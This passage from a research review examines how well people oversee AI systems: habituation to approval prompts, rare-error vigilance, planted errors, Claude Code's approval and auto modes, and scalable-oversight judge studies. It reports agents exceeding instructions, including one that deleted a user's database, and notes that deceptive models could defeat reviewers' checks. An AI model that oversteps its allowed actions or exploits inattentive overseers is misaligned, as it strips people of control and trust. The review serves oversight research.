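An overseer at work would meet the same forcing step every day, but no published trial seems to have tested such a step with AI advice over weeks or months. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, writes that researchers have evaluated these steps mainly within single sessions and warns that people may learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked more broadly at randomized trials in which an algorithm assisted people. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with how people's behavior changes as they keep using the algorithm.

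The case therefore has to rest on related evidence about people who see the same warning many times or watch for rare events.

### The nearest long studies

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month. In three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether news items were real or fake and recorded their verdict and confidence. They then discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged it again. This is a commitment-first protocol, but everyone followed it, so the experiment can't show what the protocol added. It can't measure a catch rate either, because the researchers removed the items the AI got wrong.

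The study shows how people respond to an AI that is nearly always right. After talking with it, participants changed 81% of their wrong verdicts and kept 99% of their correct ones. Their accuracy on new items, judged without help at the end of each session, fell by 15.3 percentage points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because they recognized fewer fakes. Accuracy at the start of a session, before they had used the AI that day, fell by 6.8 points, which was not significant. Tiredness within the session may explain some of the larger drop. Still, answering first and then hearing the AI's view did not improve people's own judgment, which a commitment-first protocol depends on.

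*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser extension that asked people to reflect after using a chatbot, and again when a related email arrived. The study ran for two weeks during people's ordinary work, but it had only eight participants, and the prompts came after the conversation rather than when someone had to accept or reject an output.

Wang and Baiocchi describe three effects that a better trial would measure. The immediate effect is the difference an intervention makes to people encountering it for the first time. They define the habituation effect as the difference, on the same day, between people who have had the intervention all along and people encountering it for the first time. The total effect is the sum of the two. Suppose a required question raises the catch rate from 40% to 60% on a reviewer's first day, but reviewers who have answered it for three months catch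 only 45%. The immediate effect is then 20 points, the habituation effect is −15 points, and the total effect is 5 points. Most of the laboratory experiments on forcing measured something close to the immediate effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose separating the two by having people start and stop using the tool at different, randomly chosen times. A hospital could then compare newcomers with veterans on the same day and with the same mix of patients. Many trials instead switch the tool on and off from one case to the next. This biases the results when people's habits change, because what they learn on assisted cases carries over to unassisted ones. Wang and Baiocchi's habituation effect also includes anything useful people learn, so it can be positive. Habituation in the narrower sense is only one reason an overseer might get worse.

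### Three ways to miss more errors

Habituation is easy to confuse with two other problems that also make people miss more errors, but each has a different cause.

| | What causes it | What tends to relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Seeing the same prompt many times | Time away from the prompt, or a change in it |
| Vigilance decrement | Watching for a long time without a break | Rest and shorter shifts |
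| Low-prevalence effect | Errors being rare | More errors to find, with feedback |

An overseer can be tired of watching, used to a prompt, or expecting outputs to be fine, and each can happen without the others. Someone reviewing the first output of the morning isn't tired of watching, but may have clicked through the same prompt a thousand times. An employee new to the prompt may still miss an error because the last 500 outputs were fine.

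### Habituation to security warnings

The best evidence on habituation comes from computer security, where people have ignored pop-up warnings for decades. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, showed 15 people the same 40 warnings on five consecutive days while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half changed each time they appeared, for example by gaining a symbol or a red background.

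Areas of the brain that process images responded less as a warning was repeated. People also looked at fewer points, 9.1 on average on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention only partly recovered overnight. It declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

The researchers then tested whether this affected behavior. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked phone apps from what they believed was an independent app store, and saw about five permission warnings each weekday. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. Everyone had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

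At first, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

At the end, the students still rated the risky permissions as far more worrying than the safe ones, so they could presumably still recognize almost any risky request they read. They were checking the warnings less closely. Risky permissions were too common for rarity to explain the decline, since 37% of the warnings listed one. At least part of the decline was probably habituation, because changing the warnings' appearance helped. Some students may also have concluded that the warnings didn't matter, because nothing bad happened when they ignored one, but this would not explain why the change in appearance helped.

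Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each further warning reduced the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% if the warnings looked the same and 1.2% if they changed. If those trends continued, with changing warnings people would take a little more than twice as long to become equally careless. The students saw about 70 warnings in three weeks, but an overseer of a busy AI agent could see that many in a day. The analysis covered only risky apps, so it doesn't show whether the changing warnings also put people off safe ones.

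Habituation can also spread from one prompt to another. Other experiments have found that people who are used to frequent notifications pay less attention to a security warning that looks similar, even one they have never seen. Overseers might therefore pay less attention to a forcing question that looks like other pop-ups, even the first time it appears.

### Making people act on the message

Warnings that people can't simply dismiss seem to remain more effective after repeated exposure. In a 2013 online experiment, 872 people repeatedly dismissed the same dialog box for two and a half minutes. Its text then changed to an instruction to press a different button, which would end the task early. The first time the instruction appeared, 14% of people with an ordinary dialog followed it, compared with 59% of those who had to wait a few seconds while an animation highlighted the text and 73%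 of those who had to retype the text.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, repeated the experiment with different amounts of exposure. With an ordinary dialog, heavy repetition cut the share of people who noticed a change in the text by about two thirds. Repetition also weakened some designs meant to attract attention, but not the two that made people interact with the text that changed. This is the most encouraging result for forced deliberation, which also requires people to do something with the content.

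Following a plain instruction takes no judgment, but another of the 2013 experiments required some by having people decide whether to give a program extra permissions. With an ordinary dialog, 51% granted access to all the files on their computer and 57% granted a harmless request to store a cookie. Among people who had to retype the key text, 7% granted the dangerous request and 23% granted the harmless one. When these figures are converted as before, sensitivity rises from about 0.2 to 0.7, and the false override rate rises from 43% to 77%. Retyping helped people tell the two requests apart, but it also made many of them unwilling to grant either. More than half of those who had retyped the dangerous permission could not pick it out of a list afterward. These numbers are rough, since each retyping group had only about 30 people, but they fit Bainbridge's remark about log-keeping.

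Drug safety alerts are frequent and often unhelpful, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Not all of these overrides were mistakes, because many alerts concern interactions that are minor or that the doctor already knows about. Doctors ignore alerts partly because they have become habituated and partly because they reasonably judge that many are false alarms. By comparison, radiologists in the German breast screening program accepted about half of the safety net's rare alerts.

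### Long watches and rare targets

Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiments on vigilance for the Royal Air Force, which worried that radar operators were missing submarines. People watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps for two hours. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance. Although the observers knew to look for these jumps, they missed about 15% of them in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour.

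*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) summarizes later research, which found that detection worsens with longer watches and with rarer signals. Complacency also grows as a machine's failures become rarer, but it doesn't require a long shift.

Reviewing an AI's work is more varied than watching a pointer, so the exact times probably don't apply. The effect of rarity is more relevant. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did, even though the tools were no harder to see. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to say that nothing is there.

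In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that this was mostly a change in criterion rather than sensitivity, as people missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms. That shift is dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with a weapon in a bag or a command that deletes a database.

If a model is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, its errors are one-tenth as common as the rarest targets in the 2005 experiment. Extrapolating a miss rate from that experiment would be risky, because people have more time to study an important output than a picture in a laboratory. But the effect gets worse as models improve, whereas a manager can limit the vigilance decrement with breaks.

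### How forcing steps would wear

A delay is the step most likely to lose its effect with repetition, because reviewers don't have to do anything during it. Once they know that the answer will appear after 30 seconds, they can look at something else until it does. The delay also lengthens the watch. It would add 50 minutes a day for someone who reviews 100 outputs, without giving them any more reason to expect an error.

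People can learn to fill in a required written reason by reflex, even though they can't dismiss it that way. Some students in the research proposal experiment were writing empty reasons after only a few suggestions. If the model is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves every output with the same phrase will also be right 99% of the time, so experience will rarely teach them to do better. Reviewers could also ask another AI to write the reason. It is unknown how often they would do this, but people who work with AI all day could do it easily, and the result would look more diligent than an honest short answer. An employer could check for repeated phrases or implausibly fast replies, though an AI can vary its wording.

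A commitment-first protocol resists the low-prevalence effect in one respect. The reviewer is solving the problem rather than searching the AI's answer for mistakes, so the rarity of mistakes shouldn't matter until the two answers differ. But the reviewer becomes less willing to stand by their own answer. Suppose a reviewer gets 80% of two-answer questions right and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The reviewer is right in 57% of disagreements with a model that is 75% accurate, but in only 4% of disagreements with one that is 99% accurate. After a few months with the stronger model, an attentive reviewer will have learned that disagreement nearly always means they made a mistake. It would then be sensible for them to defer in almost every disagreement, even when the model is wrong.

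People may also stop making the effort. De Jong reports that in an earlier experiment, participants engaged with a forcing step when they felt capable of reasoning for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestions. As the work gets harder for overseers, they will rely on the AI for more of it. Employers could also lose patience with forcing steps. De Jong points out that organizations adopt AI largely for speed, and that a tool with forcing steps competes with tools that offer the same help without them.

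Varying the questions should slow habituation, as varying the warnings did. Different questions could also direct attention to different parts of an output, which a new background color can't do. But the evidence so far comes only from varying the appearance of warnings. Each added question also takes time to write and answer, and varying the questions doesn't make errors less rare.

### Planted errors

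An organization can make errors less rare by deliberately adding some. Airports do this in baggage screening with software that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-rays of real bags. Screeners are told afterward that the image was a test, whether they spotted it or missed it, and the airport gets a running measure of how many threats its staff catch.

Laboratory evidence supports the idea. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to counter the low-prevalence effect, and most failed. They succeeded when they interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people received full feedback. Afterward, people kept a better criterion for a while, even though targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped. Feedback may also have helped the programmers who reviewed an agent's code.

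Researchers have begun to propose the same for AI. *The extended hollowed mind* suggests measuring how often people correct deliberately flawed suggestions, and how much time and effort they spend checking. For a very reliable model, planting errors may be the only practical way to measure what share of errors people catch. Estimating that share to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 errors. A reviewer who sees 100 outputs a day from a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time would need 1,000 working days to see that many, and nobody would know about the errors the reviewer missed. With two planted errors a day, it would take ten weeks.

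Two planted errors a day would also raise the share of wrong outputs from 0.1% to about 2%, and would take roughly 2% of the reviewer's time. The system has to intercept any planted error that the reviewer approves, which is simple for a picture of a gun but harder for a command that other software runs once it is approved. Reviewers who expect tests may reject more good outputs. They may also resent the tests, or learn to recognize them and pay less attention to everything else.

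Making the errors realistic is the hardest part. A picture of a gun resembles a real gun, but an overseer of a far stronger model needs practice on mistakes the model would make. One option is to take an output known to be correct and introduce an error, for example by reversing a condition in tested code or changing a step in a computer-checked proof. The person introducing the error doesn't need to be able to produce the original output. But inserted errors may be easier to notice than the model's own, which its reasoning failed to catch.

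Real errors discovered later, such as the faulty proof that OpenAI at first believed, would be better material, but there would be few of them, and errors that nobody has found would be left out. A third option is to have the model plant the errors. It could probably hide them well, perhaps too well for any reviewer to catch, and it would have to be trustworthy enough to disclose where they all were.

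Errors that are too easy can still be useful, because they test attention separately from ability. A reviewer who looks should catch nearly all of them, so the catch rate on easy errors mostly measures whether reviewers looked. The catch rate on hard errors shows whether reviewers can recognize an error when they look. If a team catches 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, more cognitive forcing will achieve little, and the team needs more expertise or better tools. If it catches half of the easy ones, the problem is attention. This assumes reviewers look equally closely at both kinds, which they may not do if the easy errors tend to be in obvious places.

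An organization that can make only easy errors may plant those and mistake a high score for evidence that its overseers can catch a strong model's real errors.

### Forcing only on selected outputs

An organization could instead use the forcing step only for the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a version called selective friction, in which people always see the model's prediction, with a yellow flag if the model is uncertain.

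If the flags are good, prompting reviewers only on flagged outputs helps with several problems. Suppose a model gives 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and flags 50 that include 6 of the errors. Reviewers see a twentieth as many prompts, so they habituate more slowly and have less to get through. Among the flagged outputs, 12% are wrong instead of 1%, which weakens the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers can also improve on the model more easily. On two-answer questions, they do better than deferring to it if their catch rate is more than just over 7 times their false override rate, compared with 99 times when they review every output.

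The remaining four errors are among the 950 unflagged outputs, which reviewers have in effect been told to worry about less. The "normal" tag may have had the same effect on radiologists in the German program. *Unequal Uncertainty* assumes that the model's stated uncertainty is accurate, but a far stronger model may make its most important errors confidently, and those would not be flagged.

People also infer meaning from what a system withholds. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to breathe properly. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and an AI made a separate prediction for each condition. The researchers focused on the conditions where the AI was likely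 to mislead. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the AI's wrong predictions.

For another group, the system replaced its wrong predictions with a message deferring to the clinician. This recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and clinicians left more conditions untreated than they did without AI. Before starting, they had to confirm that a hidden prediction could be either positive or negative. Many still seem to have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

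The experiment also gave the system an advantage, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The system therefore withheld every wrong prediction and few right ones. In real use, a system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. Each clinician saw only nine cases, which left little time to learn what a withheld prediction meant.

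Prompting overseers according to the damage an output could do avoids the need to predict errors. A rule could require a written answer only before an agent deletes data or sends money, regardless of how confident the model seems. Errors would still be rare among those outputs, so the low-prevalence effect would remain. But the prompts would be infrequent enough to stand out, and a missed error would do enough harm to justify many needless stops. Such a rule would have applied when Grigorev's agent proposed running "terraform destroy".

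## Approval prompts in a deployed coding agent

Claude Code, the agent that deleted Grigorev's database, has a manual mode in which it can read files freely but has to ask the user before it edits a file, runs a test or executes a command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve the action once or allow it from then on. Grigorev had turned these prompts off.

Claude Code's approval prompts are probably the largest test so far of whether people can oversee a capable model by approving its actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and one of its analyses covered about 235,000 people. Most of them should be able to judge what they are approving. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Anthropic relied on approval because the average user is a developer who can read shell commands, which are typed instructions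 to the operating system. Even so, "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks. Anthropic did not expect typical users of Claude Cowork, a similar product for office workers, to understand such commands, so it instead confined the agent to a virtual machine with access only to the folder the user selects.

Anthropic published its main evidence in August 2026, when it began making "auto mode" the default on most plans. In auto mode, an automated check approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Anthropic was therefore justifying a product change, and worse human performance made its case stronger.

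### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

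Only 143 testers rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the published counts, we can work out how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the check and a tester, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The 5% figure is based on six people, but it suggests that people also had trouble catching what the check missed.

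Testers also did worse as sessions went on, while the check's performance stayed the same. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

### Why the testers approved

Anthropic does not list the commands it used. But if they were as clearly dangerous as it says, most developers who read them should have recognized the danger, so the main problem was that testers didn't read them. For example, if testers could recognize 90% of the dangerous commands they read closely, they must have read only about 15% of them closely. The decline during sessions also suggests inattention, because people don't forget what a command does within a few hours.

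Lack of knowledge may still explain some of the misses, since someone who tests software for a living may not read shell commands fluently. Anthropic's article calls the participants "professional testers", but a chart caption quoted in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls them "paid developers".

Fatigue may not explain all of the difference between early and late prompts either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. Testers who approved everything quickly may have got through more prompts, making them more likely to end up in the late group. Some testers may have been hurrying to finish. After fifty harmless prompts, even an alert person has good reason to expect another harmless one. The later commands are less likely to have been harder to recognize,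 since the check would probably have done worse on them too.

Fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. Some may have learned in other work to approve prompts out of habit.

The testers also had no project of their own to lose. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% of the software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester might therefore have seen the danger and approved the command anyway. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

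Participants in two other experiments also had nothing real to lose, but caught far more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The table includes only the groups that reviewed each action using a basic prompt.

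| Experiment | Bad requests | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |

In these two experiments, bad requests were common and the participants' only task was to review requests, whereas prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers while they were coding. This again suggests that attention was the main problem, although Yan's requests were also in plain language, which is easier to understand than a shell command.

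### Approval rates in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic sees the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

A high approval rate is compatible with good oversight, since a careful reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that an automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. In tests, the same reviewer rejected 90% of actions in which an agent dangerously exceeded its instructions.

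The rise from 93% to 97% is similarly ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. Some users who used to reject commands may also have switched to auto mode, which was available from March.

Users reject about 3% of all commands, while testers in the experiment who had already seen 50 prompts rejected about 5% of clearly dangerous ones. If the two groups were comparable, these testers were barely more likely to reject a dangerous command than users are to reject any command. But the groups may well not be comparable, because the users were working on real projects.

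Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different tasks. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

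People's own accounts are more favorable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

### Plans and commands

Claude Code can also show its plan for a whole task before it starts. Anthropic introduced this option partly because people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual commands.

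This suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they catch errors in them. A user might reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach or have thought of another requirement. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, who said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. Most of these are disagreements about the work, which are easiest to settle before it begins. Anthropic does not report whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones, and laboratory participants often accepted plans with planted errors.

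The survey suggests that the same developer can be careful when reviewing an agent's code but not when approving its actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

Part of the reason may be that command prompts give people little to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes provide the most information, but most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Even an attentive expert would have to open the script to judge that request, so a failure that looks like inattention may be partly due to a lack of information.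 The paper examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them.

Reviewing plans cannot replace reviewing commands, though. Grigorev wanted the agent to delete duplicate resources, and a plan to do so would have looked reasonable. The danger was in the specific command and the file it relied on.

### Turning the prompts off

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts off, and that 62% of users have either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, which in effect lets it do almost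 anything.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, found similar rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. Of these files, 14.5% let the agent run any Python program and 22.2% let it delete files without asking. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything. Developers who publish their settings may not be typical, and UpGuard sells security services, but its data did not come from Anthropic.

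At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues similarly write that frustration with prompts leads Codex users to switch to a mode with no restrictions. In the company's internal traffic, they found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". Both companies were explaining new product features, so they had reason to emphasize the problem. But people outside the companies describe it too. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports.

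Users who switch off approval prompts may still oversee the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. However, users most often interrupted to give the agent missing information or a correction, and sometimes because it was slow or stuck. Watching for trouble may keep a project on course, but a command that deletes a database can finish before anyone reacts.

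### Adding a forcing step

Clicking "approve" requires a response but no reasoning, so it is not a cognitive forcing intervention. Anthropic's experiment therefore measured how people perform without forcing, and is not evidence that forcing fails. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment in which some testers had to answer a question first.

The result gives some reason to expect forcing to help. If testers could recognize most of the commands but read few of them, a step that made them read could greatly raise the catch rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests one such step, requiring reviewers to give a reason tied to evidence before they accept a high-risk change. Interruption alone seems to have a limited effect. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that alerts that halted people's work helped more of them notice a compromised agent,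 but most still did not.

Better information at the prompt can also help. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, one interface showed the user's original instructions, the exact action, and the combined effect of that action and earlier steps. People using it caught 76% of unsafe requests, compared with 45% for those using the plain prompt. But they also rejected 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%, and typically took 33 seconds per decision instead of 16. Users of either interface were about five times as likely to reject an unsafe request as a legitimate one. The fuller prompt would therefore be worth using only where approving an unsafe request is much worse than rejecting a legitimate one.

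Getting people to think about risks in advance did not make them stricter in Yan's experiment. One group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of these rules, then approved 67% of the overstepping requests that came back to them. People who set no rules and reviewed every action approved 40%. The groups aren't directly comparable, because some of the rule-setters joined later without random assignment, and rule-setters saw only the requests that their rules sent back. Still, the result suggests that people who express caution beforehand may not act on it when a prompt appears.

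The larger obstacle is the number of prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a 30-second forcing step on every command would take more than eight hours per dangerous command, even if the user caught them all. People who already switch off a one-click prompt are unlikely to accept that. A step that triples the catch rate among people who keep it, but leads many others to turn off their prompts, could leave users less safe overall.

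Automated review could reduce approval prompts enough to make cognitive forcing practical. In an illustrative example based on OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions would have required human approval under the old system. With automated review, only three stopped for the user's input. Requiring thirty seconds of thought about each would take a minute and a half in total. But the user would no longer see dangerous actions that the automated reviewer wrongly approved.

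Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it changes production systems, where a mistake could do the most damage. In March, it tested its check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. Some of these actions were in the test set because an employee had refused to approve them, so people with their own work at stake do catch some dangerous commands. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

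## Human judges in scalable oversight experiments

Most users of Claude Code could probably recognize a dangerous command if they read it. Researchers who study scalable oversight are more interested in problems that people can't spot just by reading. They give participants questions they can't reliably answer alone and an AI that knows more, then measure whether participants can tell when the AI is wrong. Judging the answer is the participants' whole task, and they often spend many minutes on it, so inattention explains fewer of their mistakes than it does for Claude Code users.

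### Committing to an answer, then questioning the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, came closest to testing cognitive forcing in this setting. In the first of their two studies, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then questioned a chatbot from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series and gave their final probabilities, typically spending about seven minutes per question. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had asked it every question beforehand, and its direct answers were right for exactly three of each participant's four questions.

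Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This resembles the medical advice to "consider the opposite", except that the AI supplies the opposing case.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own, little better than guessing, and 71% of the time after the conversation. The researchers had expected participants to beat the model, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting all of its direct answers.

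The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 questions, and participants corrected 72 of those (37.5%). Their overall score implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they needed to be three times as likely. Their sensitivity was about 0.6, close to the 0.5 for people with a forcing step in the meal experiment.

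The 37.5% figure overstates how often people caught the model's errors. When Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations, they found 20 in which the model had given the right answer after all. In another 12, the person had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up, or apparently entered the wrong choice by accident. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of all 192 conversations, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose wrong beliefs are consistent, or one that deceives competently.

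Because everyone recorded a judgment first, the study can't show whether this helped. It does show that people still defer heavily after recording their own judgment. The average probability they gave to the model's direct answer rose from 53% to 81%. Deferring was mostly sensible, because their first judgments were little more than guesses. If their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, they would have been right in only 29% of their disagreements with it.

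Reading both arguments made people move less toward the model's answer. It also made them more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, which was not a significant improvement. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other group's greater confidence in the model, which was usually right.

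### Twenty minutes of research per question

These participants might have done better with more time and some way to check facts, both of which the second study provided. The researchers paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered nearly the same subjects as before. For each one, participants stated a probability, read an answer and argument by a 2023 version of GPT-4, and adjusted their probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens, and gave a final probability. The model was again right 75% of the time.

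Half of the freelancers also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, each with a priority. For a translation into Lojban, for example, one item was to look up the exact meaning of the two verbs that differed between the options. This is a mild form of forced deliberation because participants could ignore the questions.

Participants without the list were right 74% of the time, and those with it 73%. After about 16 hours of research each, they did roughly as well as if they had accepted every AI answer. Ten other people, who had only web search and no AI answer, were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, although two others scored 50% and 58%. A group of ten is too small to show that people do better without the AI, but seeing its answers gave little visible help to those who were willing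 to do the research.

During their research, participants on average became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of the study, when they earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants grew more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. A wrong argument can contain many true statements, so people can check them one by one and feel reassured without testing the step that fails. Alternatively, the AI may have been wrong on questions where the material a layperson finds online is misleading.

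The list of questions didn't solve this problem. Participants with the list moved toward wrong answers just as much as those without it, and moved less toward right ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, though for every wrong answer they judged at least one question likely to help. Participants had to pick out the useful questions from about half a dozen, and doing that well takes some of the knowledge they lacked.

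This is fairly direct evidence about overseers who check a model's answers but can't tell whether they are right. Twenty minutes of research is far more scrutiny than any forcing step would produce, and it did not make people better than the model. The models in both studies date from 2023, and a current model would probably get many more of these questions right.

### What judges already know

Earlier results looked more promising. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. The researchers thought that careful questioning of the model had contributed to this success.

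Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found a different pattern on the exam questions. People whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. In a replication, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning helped people catch errors, longer conversations should have been associated with better answers. The researchers suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

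The evidence for this is indirect. People may also have sent more messages on the hardest questions, which would produce the same pattern even if each message helped. On the reading comprehension test, the number of messages was not clearly related to accuracy, so prior knowledge may not explain that result.

Still, the explanation matters because this strategy helps less as models improve. Suppose people know the answers to a fifth of the questions for certain and defer to the model on the rest. If the model is right on 75% of both kinds of question, they will be right on 80% overall. If it is right on 99%, they will be right on 99.2%. The gain over the model alone shrinks from 5 percentage points to 0.2, and in practice it would shrink further, because a model that knows more than its overseers is unlikely to be wrong about the things they know for certain.

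### Evidence without a verdict

People can still help if they see the cases that are hardest for the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind showed this in a fact-checking experiment, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Specially trained raters had already judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often its verdicts agreed.

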